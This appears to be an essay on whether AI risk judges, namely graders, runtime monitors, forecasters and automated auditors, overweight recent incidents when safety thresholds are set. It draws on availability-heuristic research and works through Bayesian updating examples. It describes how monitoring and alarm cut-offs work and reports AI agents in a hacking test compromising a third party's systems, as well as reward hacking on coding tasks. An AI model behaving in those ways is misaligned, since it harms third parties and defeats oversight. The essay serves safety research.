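# Do AI judges of risk overweight recent incidents when safety thresholds are set?

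## AI judges of risk, safety thresholds and the claim to be tested

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release and monitor them for misconduct afterwards. Expert human testers are expensive, so developers and researchers now give much of this work to other AI models. A model may read the record of a test and score how badly the tested system behaved, watch a running system and raise an alarm, estimate the probability of a cyberattack, or pick out the past failures that the makers of a new product should worry about. The term *AI risk judge* covers all of these and means any model, or system built on one, whose probability, score or ranking of risk people use in a safety decision.

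Reports of AI failures often reach the public, and some get far more attention than others. An AI judge that gave too much weight to the latest reports would overestimate the chance of a repeat, leading testers to recheck the same problems and leave other dangers unexamined. Whether AI judges do this is an empirical question, but testing it requires definitions first, especially of "threshold", which has several meanings in AI safety.

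### Four kinds of judge

Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, contains a typical *grader*. One model invents a situation and plays the user and the surrounding software, the system under test responds, and a separate judge model, the grader, reads the transcript and scores the behaviour from 1 to 10. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, averaged the scores of three judge models because the single judge they had first chosen refused too often. The three agreed only moderately. According to *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), Petri's developers found that absolute scores shift with the mix of test scenarios while comparisons between models remain informative, so a fixed cut-off on such a score is less reliable than a ranking. Rankings can also determine which transcripts are investigated. In *AuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing methods on models with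 hidden behaviours, a grader scored about 318 transcripts per model, and only the 50 most worrying went to the AI agent that investigated the model.

A *monitor* works while the system runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one that starts with small classifiers, which inspect a model's internal activity at every token (word fragment) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

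A *forecaster* gives probabilities. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) adapted the Delphi method, in which experts estimate a quantity separately, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons and then revise. Its experts were language models playing five roles, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and most of the questions concerned AI-aided cyberattacks. The panels are inexpensive to rerun when news arrives. In a side test on sea-level rise, adding later observations to the briefing lowered one model's median estimates by 11 to 28%. So these forecasters do respond to new evidence, but nobody can yet check whether they adjust by the right amount. Simulated experts also have blind spots. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared them with human experts on a ransomware model and found much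 larger disagreement on quantities than on probabilities, with the models' figures often lower by up to 70%.

An *automated auditor* ranks what to test or worry about. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents one for teams with a new AI product. The auditor compares the product with past incidents on eight features, such as application domain and type of user, adds a measure of how similar the descriptions are, and returns the five best matches. It also shows ratings of likelihood, harm and urgency, which the user can adjust. The matching formula ignores an incident's date, but most of the incidents it can choose from are recent. Of the 2,034 incidents, 1,688 belong to the collection for November 2024 to June 2026, and 346 to the eighteen months before. The monthly rate rose more than fourfold, which could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more diligent recording. Other auditors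 use what they have already found to decide what to test. In *CART* (2026), a method of red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to expose its failures), each test helps determine the next.

### Incidents, exposure and calibration

An *incident* is a recorded event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused harm, or acted without authorisation. In the 2026 Hugging Face incident, for example, AI agents taking a hacking test compromised a third party's systems. The incident is named after a platform for sharing AI models. *Exposure* is the amount of use or testing in which an incident could have happened, counted in runs, hours or conversations. The *base rate* is the number of incidents of a given kind divided by the exposure.

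Suppose a developer logs 3 unauthorised actions in 60,000 runs in spring and 6 in 240,000 runs in autumn. The count has doubled, but the base rate has halved, from 1 in 20,000 runs to 1 in 40,000. Anyone who reads only the incident reports will see the doubling and miss the fall in the rate.

Safety tests have a similar problem with exposure. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% reduce safety to pass-or-fail rates and treat these as probabilities. They propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, a difference of under three points. After the adjustment, the expected frequencies of failure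 to refuse are about 1.1 and 6.9 per 100,000 queries, a sixfold difference.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given 10% happen about 10% of the time. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not; lower is better. Say a forecaster gives each of 100 deployments a 10% chance of an incident within a month, and ten of them have one. The forecasts are calibrated, and their Brier score is

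(10 × 0.9² + 90 × 0.1²) / 100 = 0.09.

A forecaster that had a recent failure in its briefing and put every deployment at 30% would score

(10 × 0.7² + 90 × 0.3²) / 100 = 0.13.

The Brier score also rewards distinguishing deployments that fail from those that don't. A forecaster that gave a 100% chance of failure to the ten deployments that failed and 0% to the rest would score 0, the best possible score.

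Many quantities that matter for AI safety never yield a score of this kind. Lorenz and Fritz distinguish forecasting an event, which will either happen or not, from estimating a hidden rate, such as the chance that an attacker of a given skill breaches a given defence. One breach is compatible with a wide range of rates. They therefore checked calibration on a substitute by withholding an AI agent's published success rate on a set of hacking tasks and having the panel estimate it from other agents' results. For two frontier models, the gap between predicted and observed rates, averaged over groups of similar predictions, was 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. This is a good result on test scores, but it doesn't show how the same panel would respond to a real incident. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that public forecasting benchmarks do not yet target the technical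 questions most relevant to AI risk.

### Three things called a threshold

A *safety threshold* is a level of measured capability, estimated risk or alarm score at which a stated action is required. An incident matters differently for each of these three measures.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company prepares for severe harm, by which it means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas, each with two capability levels: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve AI. A model at *High* could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model at *Critical* could open a new route with no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not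 it plans a release. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many hardened critical systems without human help.

For its automated tests, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a given level. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, weighs the results with the other evidence. It can conclude that the model has or has not reached the level, or ask human experts or outside testers to investigate further. The group then recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The company can also act before the evidence is complete. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber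 capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra.

The definitions of High and Critical describe abilities, so a run of incidents does not by itself move a model from one to the other. OpenAI treats past deployment as an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that new kinds of risk may call for significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". Those harms have a base rate of zero, so a judge that relied on the base rate would badly underestimate the risk.

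**Alarm cut-offs.** A monitor produces a score, and someone has to choose the score at which it interrupts a task. A lower cut-off catches more misconduct but also stops more innocent work. OpenAI warned users in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its monitor would sometimes pause legitimate tasks, and promised to keep "calibrating" its safeguards to reduce this. Here "calibrating" means adjusting the safeguards, not making probability estimates match the facts. After an incident, a developer can lower the cut-off without changing its estimate of how often misconduct occurs.

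**Limits on estimated risk.** In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues (2024) describe a limit on how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider such risk limits more principled than capability levels but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend using risk limits to help set capability levels, then deciding mainly by those levels, with a larger role for risk limits if estimates improve. A probability from an AI forecaster would matter most under a risk limit.

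Developers still mostly base their safety thresholds on capability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts them with older safety-critical industries, which multiply the severity of a harm by its likelihood. A risk limit needs both a definition of the harm and an acceptable probability of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that OpenAI defines severe harm but attaches no acceptable probability to it.

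### From an estimate to a decision

A textbook rule links a risk estimate to a choice: act when the probability of a loss times its size exceeds the cost of acting, or *p* × *L* > *C*. Take a failure with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this year and a loss of $50 million if it does. The expected loss is $50,000. A safeguard that removes the risk entirely costs $80,000, so by this rule the developer should not buy it. (If the safeguard removed only half the risk, only half the expected loss would count in its favour.)

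Then a similar system fails at another company. The developer may learn that such failures are more likely than it had thought. At 2 in 1,000, the expected loss is $100,000, and the safeguard is worth buying. The developer may instead learn that the damage spreads further than anyone assumed. With the probability unchanged, a loss of $100 million leads to the same decision. Or both estimates may stay the same while the developer's *risk tolerance*, the amount of expected harm it accepts, changes. Under the plain rule, the tolerance equals the cost of the safeguard, $80,000. A board under public scrutiny might accept only $40,000, and it would then buy the safeguard even though the estimated risk had not changed.

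A safeguard may become stricter after an incident because the judge tolerates less risk, expects a larger loss, or considers harm more probable. An outsider sees the same result in each case. The first two reasons don't show whether the judge got the probability wrong, and even a doubled probability may be correct. *Overweighting* means changing an estimate more in response to a new incident than the evidence and the pace of change in the systems justify. How much change is justified depends on how much the judge already knew.

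### The claim in three premises

The claim that AI risk judges overweight recent incidents, and that safety thresholds suffer for it, needs three things to be true:

1. **Sampling.** The incidents a judge sees are not a fair sample.
2. **Updating.** Judges move too far on the recent ones.
3. **Transmission.** Their movement reaches thresholds and test priorities.

Each could fail alone, and each needs a different fix. A skewed record would mislead even a judge that weighed every report perfectly, and retraining the judge would not help. If the judge overreacts to a fair record, collecting more incident reports will not correct that. An overreaction may change no decision if the Safety Advisory Group notices and discounts it.

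A skewed incident record can also distort the test used to check a judge. *LITMUS* (2026) is an automated method for finding the risks of a planned AI application. It treats high agreement with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, as a sign of success. An assessor that missed the same risks as the database would do well on that test.

Most existing experiments on how language models update their estimates concern subjects other than safety risk. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test in which a language model estimates the probability of an outcome with and without a recent example of it. The test shows whether the example changes the estimate, but some change may be justified because a recent example is also evidence. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) comes closer to measuring error because its general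 forecasting questions have known answers. Recent news sometimes improved the models' forecasts and sometimes made them worse, partly through recency bias.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%. Newer models did not give higher figures than older ones, though their training data presumably covers more incidents. This is only weak evidence against the idea that news of incidents simply raises models' estimates, because the answers probably echo published polls of experts and the experiment did not vary the models' exposure to incidents.

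As of December 2026, searches of the preprint literature have found no study that tests all three premises together on AI risk. The closest is an experiment by Slater and colleagues, who gave Petri's auditor, the model that invents the test situations, records of how the target model had behaved on a related benchmark. Scores for reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks, rose in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on the 10-point scale. Information about past behaviour can therefore change the measured risk a great deal. But a short description of the benchmark, without any records, produced most of the rise, and the effect of the records disappeared when the researchers framed the same behaviour differently. The researchers did not vary how recent the records were. They also had no true rate of reward hacking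 to compare with the scores, and an auditor that provokes more bad behaviour may just be a more effective test.

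## The availability heuristic: what people do after a vivid event

The idea that AI judges might overreact to recent incidents comes from research on people. Psychologists have studied for half a century how memorable events affect estimates of frequency, and others have done field studies of what people do after a flood or a medical accident. Vividness and recency are easy to confuse in this work, but they differ, since a plane crash stays vivid for decades. The best-known experiments test vividness, and the field studies come closer to testing recency.

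### Judging frequency from memory

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the *availability heuristic*. It usually works, because common events are easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable.

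In their most cited experiment, people listened to a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. One group of 86 listeners wrote down the names they remembered, on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. A second group of 99 judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly picked the sex with the famous names. The numbers of men and women differed by only one, so the experiment shows the direction of the error but little about its size.

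Tversky and Kahneman extended the idea to risk with examples, not an experiment. They suggested that many readers would have noticed that an accident seems more probable for a while after they pass an overturned car. They also imagined a clinician wondering whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. Attempts are memorable, so the clinician recalls past patients who made one, notices that nearly all were depressed, and concludes that this patient is in danger. The relevant figure is the share of depressed patients who attempt suicide, but the clinician has forgotten most of those who never did. In the vocabulary of AI incidents, those forgotten patients are part of the exposure.

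However, people estimate relative frequencies quite accurately when an event repeats hundreds of times, as in experiments where coloured lights flash over 1,000 trials. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people then rely on a general sense of the rate rather than on single examples.

The famous-names result has two possible explanations. Listeners may have noticed that the famous names came to mind easily and taken this as a sign that there were more of them. Or they may have counted the names they could recall, which included too many famous people. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) tested these explanations against each other in *Ease of retrieval as information*. They asked 40 students to describe either six or twelve times they had behaved assertively, or unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness on a 10-point scale. Recalling six examples is easy, but recalling twelve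 is hard. If people judge by the examples they recall, describing twelve assertive episodes should leave them feeling more assertive than describing six.

Instead, students who recalled twelve assertive episodes rated themselves less assertive on average (5.2) than those who recalled six (6.3). Students who recalled twelve unassertive episodes rated themselves more assertive (6.2) than those who recalled six (5.2). The students apparently reasoned that if examples of assertiveness were so hard to find, they could not be very assertive. With only nine or ten people in each group, the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but a second experiment with 158 students reproduced it.

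A third experiment tested this explanation. Students did the same task while listening to music that, they were told, helped or hindered such memories. Those who could attribute the ease or difficulty to the music stopped treating it as information about themselves. This reversed the earlier pattern, and they rated themselves as more assertive after recalling twelve assertive examples than after recalling six. All these ratings concern personality, which is quite different from the frequency of accidents. Wänke, Schwarz and Bless (1995), in *The availability heuristic revisited*, applied the same approach to frequency estimates and got a similar result, though from only 28 students. Estimates were lowest when people believed that something irrelevant had made recall easier.

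### Causes of death and the news

*Judged frequency of lethal events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1978) is the textbook case for the effect of publicity on risk estimates. American participants estimated how many people in the country die each year from each of 41 causes. Tornadoes, floods, botulism and homicide were among the causes they overestimated most, and diabetes, stroke and heart disease were among those they underestimated. Newspapers had a similar slant. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, but the newspaper the researchers examined reported it 9.6 times as often. Many later writers concluded that news coverage distorts people's sense of what is likely to kill them.

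Lichtenstein and colleagues based their conclusion about dramatic risks on which causes lay above and below a fitted line, and did not test statistically whether dramatic and undramatic causes differed. Pachur (2024) ran such a test in *The perception of dramatic risks* and also checked whether the finding replicates. He searched all 816 articles that had cited the 1978 paper and asked a society of decision researchers for unpublished data. Studies had to cover at least 20 of the 41 causes. Besides the original, only two datasets, one from Germany and one from Switzerland, contained both people's estimates and a measure of media coverage. Pachur had helped to collect both datasets.

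He classed 22 of the causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, following remarks in the original papers, and left two unclassified. As a check, 250 people rated how dramatic each cause was, and their ratings largely matched his classification.

To compare newspapers, estimates and death statistics on one scale, Pachur converted each into a relative rank,

(*r* − 1) / (*N* − 1),

where *r* is a cause's position counted from the least frequent and *N* is the number of causes. Suppose a cause is 11th of 41 in actual deaths, 31st in media coverage and 13th in people's estimates. Its relative ranks are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.30. The media distortion is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, and the distortion in people's judgment is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05.

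Pachur then asked whether dramatic causes had larger distortions than undramatic causes of similar actual rank. He expressed the evidence as a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well two models predict the data. Here, one model includes drama and the other omits it. A factor of 8 means the data are eight times as probable under the model with drama, and a factor of 0.2 means they are five times as probable under the model without it.

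| Dataset | People giving estimates | Bayes factor, media coverage | Bayes factor, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 74 | 747 | 8.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 45 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 85 | 15,941 | 0.22 |
| All three together | 204 | 2,430 | 0.14 |

The media exaggerated dramatic causes in all three countries. Using the 250 people's ratings instead of the two-way sorting raises the weak German figure to 62. People's estimates followed the same pattern only in the original American data. Across the three datasets, drama shifted a cause's place in the media ranking by about 25% of the scale, and its place in people's estimates by about 3%.

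This is good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't exclude a small one. When Pachur added eight more datasets that had estimates but no media measure, the combined Bayes factor rose to 0.40, or 0.67 with the drama ratings. Both still lean towards no effect, but are inconclusive by his own scale. Comparing ranks also misses some errors, because someone who thinks homicide kills ten times as many people as it does may still put it in the right place on the list. Such an error matters little if an AI judge only ranks what to test, but it matters a good deal if people compare the judge's estimate with a risk limit.

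In all three datasets, the number of cases a person could recall among family, friends and acquaintances best predicted their estimates. The Bayes factor for a link with the estimates was 120 for these personal cases and 0.17 for media coverage. Pachur infers that people keep track of where an example came from and discount those they know only from the media. That would be sensible, since deaths among acquaintances followed the true frequencies somewhat more closely than media coverage did. His data cannot show whether people recall news stories and set them aside or don't think of them when they estimate. He does not deny that coverage can affect how worried people are or what they want governments to do.

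### After a flood

This evidence does not test the effect of recency, because a list of yearly deaths has no latest event. Floods offer a better test because the risk in a given place changes slowly and the records go back decades. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) tracked purchases of flood insurance across the United States. The federal government sets the premiums, and a homeowner pays the same after a flood as before, so a change in price cannot explain a change in demand.

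In communities hit by a large regional flood between 1990 and 2007, the number of flood insurance policies per person rose by 8% in the year of the flood and was 9% above its pre-flood level a year later. The increase then shrank, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from zero. When a second flood hit the same community, the same rise and decline followed. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014), which covers the state of Georgia from 1978 to 2010, also reports an increase that faded quickly.

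A flood is evidence of flood risk, so some increase in insurance purchases afterward would be reasonable. But in a place with fifty years of records, one more flood should change the estimated risk only a little. Gallagher simulated homeowners who used the full record from 1958 to 2007 and updated correctly after each flood, assuming that the local risk stayed constant. Their beliefs did not rise and fall as actual insurance purchases did. A model in which older floods counted for less fit the purchases better.

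A town could overweight recent floods because residents forget older ones or, even if nobody forgets, because newcomers may know only of the floods since they arrived. Purchases fell back faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, and Gallagher could reproduce the overall pattern with a model that used actual migration rates. However, counties with many newcomers did not react more strongly to a flood. Gallagher could not separate the two explanations because the records count policies by community and do not follow individual owners.

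Publicity also had its own effect. When part of a television market flooded, local news carried about three times as many stories about floods. Communities in the same market that had stayed dry also bought more insurance. Their increase was about a third as large as in the flooded communities, and it lasted six years. They reacted equally whether or not the flooded community had a flood history like their own. If they had treated the news purely as evidence about their own risk, they should have reacted more strongly to a flood in a similar place.

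Gallagher's result is hard to reconcile with Pachur's finding that people discount media examples, possibly because Pachur studied estimates and Gallagher studied purchases. A news story can remind people to buy insurance they already thought worthwhile without changing their view of the probability.

The extra insurance also may not have been a mistake. People who discount old floods tend to underestimate the danger in ordinary years, so a jump after a flood may bring them closer to the right level. Gallagher thought that longer insurance contracts, which would keep coverage at its post-flood level, would probably benefit homeowners. But he cautioned that most owners pay 30–40% more than their expected losses, and that some of the dry communities may have bought too much. An estimate that starts too low can therefore rise too much after a new event and still end up closer to the truth.

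The main weakness may be in how people use old evidence. In a summary of his work, Gallagher (2014) compared the floods with a cluster of cancer cases that all occurred within three years. Davis had earlier found that a standard model of learning fitted people's reactions to the cancer cases. Homeowners did worse with floods spread over decades, even though official maps had already summarised the history for them.

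### After a bleed

Doctors see the consequences of their decisions and have strong professional reasons to judge risk well. Warfarin prevents blood clots and so reduces the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but it can also cause serious bleeding. In *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) used Ontario health records to find doctors whose patients had been admitted to hospital with a major bleed while taking warfarin. For each doctor, they compared two other patients with atrial fibrillation: the last one treated in the 90 days before the bleed and the first one treated in the 90 days after.

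Doctors prescribed warfarin to 48.5% of the patients they saw before the bleed and 41.9% of those they saw afterwards. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of a prescription were 21% lower in the later group, though the uncertainty range just reached no change. More than nine in ten patients in both groups were at high risk of stroke, so the later patients were no less suitable for the drug. Prescriptions for ACE inhibitors, blood-pressure drugs that served as a comparison, did not fall.

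The researchers repeated the exercise for doctors whose patient had suffered a stroke while not taking warfarin. If doctors simply gave too much weight to their latest bad outcome, these doctors should have prescribed more warfarin. Their odds of prescribing it were 5% lower in the first 90 days after the stroke, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The sample was only large enough to reliably detect an increase of about 30% or more, so a smaller increase remains possible.

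Choudhry and colleagues offer two explanations. One is availability, since a major bleed is dramatic and easy to remember. The other is regret, as a doctor may feel responsible for a bleed caused by a drug they prescribed but attribute a stroke to the disease. Regret would explain the difference between bleeds and strokes better than availability does, because a stroke is also dramatic. It would also mean that the doctors' risk tolerance may have changed while their estimate of the risk stayed the same. Prescription records don't show whether a doctor's tolerance or estimate changed.

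The timing also doesn't fit a simple recency effect, which should be strongest at first and then fade. The odds were 21% lower in the first three months, 40% lower in the next three, and still 28% lower at nine to twelve months. Some doctors may have learned of the bleed late, which would have made the first figure smaller.

### Quiet periods and complacency

Serious accidents are rare, so people who judge risk from recent experience will usually have seen none and will underestimate the risk. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of flooding each year, and its owner estimates the risk from the last ten years alone. The chance of ten years without a flood is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so about nine in ten such owners will put the risk at zero. The rest will put it at 10% or more, which is at least ten times too high. Every owner's estimate is wrong, but the estimates average about 1% over many owners.

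Hertwig and colleagues showed a similar effect in the laboratory in 2004. Some participants read a description of two gambles that included the probabilities. Others drew outcomes from the gambles one at a time, for as long as they liked, before choosing. Those who drew outcomes chose as if rare ones mattered less than their probabilities warranted. Many had stopped drawing before a rare outcome appeared as often as it should, and later draws influenced their choices more than earlier ones. People who read the probabilities tended to give rare outcomes too much weight.

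Outside the laboratory, people often neglect rare disasters. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* notes that relatively few people in flood-prone parts of the United States have chosen to insure against floods, and that companies often fail to protect themselves against rare catastrophes. A memorable flood can make people more careful about floods of that size but leave them unprepared for a larger one. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study of flood plains by Kates, who found that managers seemed to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about.

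### When alarm spreads

In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the *availability cascade*, in which a report makes a danger easy to think of, so more people mention it, which makes it even easier to think of. Some people come to believe in the danger because others seem to. Others keep their doubts to themselves for fear of looking callous or ignorant. Journalists, politicians and campaigners can speed this up when they gain from the attention. Kuran and Sunstein's examples include Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste, and the 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples. In their view, public pressure in such cases led to costly measures against exaggerated risks. They proposed peer review of agencies' plans and a committee to compare risks across government.

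Paul Slovic, a psychologist who co-wrote the 1978 study of causes of death, represents a different view, that public priorities deserve respect even when they don't follow the death statistics. If people think it worse to be killed by a shark than by lightning, they may reasonably spend more per death on preventing shark attacks. They may have the probabilities right and care more about one kind of harm.

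A cascade looks much like a justified alarm while it is happening, so an observer needs a separate estimate of the risk to tell which it is. Early campaigners for AIDS research used publicity in the same way, and many people thought the disease had received too little attention. Pachur's results also weaken the first step of the theory, that news coverage changes people's estimates of frequency. They don't rule out that coverage raises public concern, which may be enough to change policy.

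### From people to AI judges

Of the two explanations for the famous-names result, the lopsided sample is easier to apply to a machine because it doesn't require feelings. The judge only has to estimate frequency from the examples it retrieves. An AI auditor that looks up similar past incidents could make the clinician's mistake if its database contains failures but no record of uneventful use.

The feeling of ease is harder to apply to language models. Nobody has shown that a model finds some memories easier to recall than others in the sense that Schwarz and colleagues meant. A model may be more likely to mention an incident that appeared often in its training text, which could have a similar effect on its estimates, but that would be a different mechanism and would need its own test. Regret and fear of disapproval belong to people, but they could still affect a safety decision through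 the staff who set an alarm cut-off, or through training, if the people who rate a model's answers penalize missed dangers more than false alarms.

Human forgetting does not carry over directly to AI models. A model can read a full fifty-year record each time it makes an estimate, provided someone supplies it. If the briefing covers only the past year, the model lacks the earlier history, like a newcomer to a flood plain. The nine-year effect in flood insurance reflects how people move house, remember and renew their policies, so it does not indicate how long any effect would last in a model.

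Studies of people suggest three experiments that could be run on language models. The first would give a judge the same incident as a news story and as an entry in a test log, with the same facts and number of runs. A judge that discounts media examples, as Pachur thinks people do, would change its estimate less after the news story. The second, modeled on the warfarin study, would compare the judge's responses to an incident caused by a safeguard and to one that a missing safeguard allowed. The third would give the judge a long record without incidents and check whether its estimate falls too close to zero, since a judge that overweights recent evidence should err in quiet periods as well as after a failure.

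## How much weight a new incident deserves

These experiments can show that a judge overreacts only if there is a right amount to react. That amount depends mainly on how much the judge already knew and how fast the risk is changing. Both can be quantified, at least roughly.

### One record, three judges

Suppose a developer runs the same number of agent tasks every month for 24 months. Single incidents happened 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23 months ago, and three happened in the latest month. The developer has set a risk limit of one incident a month, and it stops and reviews its safeguards if the estimated rate exceeds that limit.

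A judge that treats all months alike divides 9 incidents by 24 months and gets 0.375 a month. Other judges use a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which they multiply the weight of an observation for each month that passes. With a factor of 0.9, the latest month has a weight of 1, the month before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. The estimate is the weighted number of incidents divided by the weighted number of months:

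4.95 / 9.20 = 0.54 a month.

With a factor of 0.5, the weights halve every month, and the same record gives

3.13 / 2.00 = 1.57 a month.

Only this last judge crosses the limit. The first two columns below show that the cluster moved it much further than it moved the others. The other two columns cover the period after the cluster, with no further incidents.

| Judge | Month before the cluster | Month of the cluster | One quiet month later | Twelve quiet months later |
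|---|---|---|---|---|
| All months equal | 0.26 | 0.375 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Discount factor 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 0.13 | 1.57 | 0.78 | 0.0004 |

The 0.5 judge's estimate drops back under the limit after a single month without incidents. Twelve months after the cluster, with no incidents since, it is down to about one incident in 200 years, for a system that had nine in its first two years. That is by far the lowest estimate from any of the judges, although this judge's earlier estimate was the highest.

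A year without incidents is some evidence that the rate has fallen, but this judge has no basis for such a low figure. Its weights add up to only two months of data, and a system with a true rate of 1.5 incidents a month would have none in two months about 5% of the time. A judge that discounts old data this quickly should be very unsure of its estimate, and a weighted average alone doesn't show that uncertainty.

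The cluster may be chance. If the rate had been 0.375 incidents a month all along, about one month in 150 would have three or more incidents, and the chance of at least one such month in two years would be about 15%. This assumes the incidents are independent. Three incidents with a common cause, such as a single faulty test environment, are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

### When discounting is right

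If the true rate never changes, the equal-weights judge is right and any discounting of old observations discards useful data. Discounting helps when old observations describe systems or conditions that no longer exist. A simple model of how the rate drifts gives the right amount of discounting.

Suppose the true rate moves each month by a random step, up or down, with variance *W*. (A quantity that moves like this follows a *random walk*.) The number of incidents the judge sees is the true rate plus noise with variance *V*. Each month the judge updates its estimate:

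new estimate = old estimate + *K* × (latest count − old estimate).

*K* is the weight on the newest observation. If it is too low, the estimate is slow to reflect real changes, and if it is too high, the estimate reacts to noise. Over a long record, this rule gives the same estimate as a discount factor of 1 − *K*, so the factors of 0.9 and 0.5 correspond to *K* = 0.1 and *K* = 0.5.

The best *K* is the judge's own uncertainty about the rate as a share of the total uncertainty, which also includes the noise in the new count. Once the process has settled down, the variance of the judge's estimate just after an update is *KV*. A month of drift adds *W*. So

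*K* = (*KV* + *W*) / (*KV* + *W* + *V*),

and rearranging gives

*q* = *K*² / (1 − *K*),

where *q* = *W*/*V*, the variance of the drift divided by the variance of the noise. This is a simple case of the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects.

A *K* of 0.1 is right when *q* is about 0.011, and a *K* of 0.5 is right when *q* is 0.5. Each *K* corresponds to an *evidence weight*, the number of new observations that the judge's existing belief is worth. It equals (1 − *K*)/*K*, which is nine months of data for the judge with a *K* of 0.1 and one month for the judge with a *K* of 0.5. An experimenter can measure a language model's evidence weight without knowing how the model arrives at its answers.

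In the 24-month example, the noise variance is about 0.375, because the variance of a count of independent events equals its average. The true rate would have to move by about 0.065 in a typical month for the 0.9 judge to be right, and by about 0.43 for the 0.5 judge. The second figure is more than the rate itself, so the risk would routinely have to double or disappear within a month. The 0.5 judge therefore overweights the cluster, unless the developer has reason to think its system is that unstable.

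The formula assumes that the steps have no preferred direction and the same variance every month, that the noise variance is constant, and that exposure is equal. Most of these assumptions fit rare incidents poorly. A typical downward step of 0.43 from a rate of 0.375 would make the rate negative, which is impossible, and the noise grows with the rate. Monthly counts are also whole numbers, never 0.375, so the rule's estimate overshoots a little after every incident and then falls until the next.

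A judge can reduce these problems by starting from what is known about similar systems. Suppose comparable products have averaged one incident every four months, and the judge counts this as four months of extra data. With a discount factor of 0.5, its estimate in the month of the cluster is

(1 + 3.13) / (4 + 2.00) = 0.69 a month,

which is below the limit. After twelve quiet months it is 0.17, where the same judge without the extra data had practically zero. A modest amount of outside information removes both the false alarm and most of the complacency. Of course, it only helps if the comparable products really are comparable.

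### What a single event can prove

The drift model assumes the judge already has a reasonable idea of the rate. Sometimes an incident shows that the judge had the wrong idea altogether, and then that one event can justify a very large change.

Take a new agent that fails either in 5% of runs or in 0.01% of them. The judge gives the high rate a 10% chance and the low rate a 90% chance. The agent then fails in its first run. A failure was 500 times as likely under the high rate, so the odds on the high rate go from 1 to 9 to 500 to 9. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

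(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.0001) = 0.98.

The expected failure rate rises from 0.5% to 4.9%, almost tenfold, and the whole increase is justified. If the next run also fails, the expected rate rises only to 5.0%. The first failure therefore deserves far more weight than the second, a difference that no constant discount factor can reproduce. Yet the second and third failures of a kind often get more coverage than the first, because journalists then have a pattern to write about.

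The conclusion depends heavily on how many runs there were. The table shows what the same judge should believe if there were more runs but still exactly one failure.

| Runs containing the one failure | Probability that the rate is 5% | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 82% | 4.1% |
| 100 | 26% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.01% |

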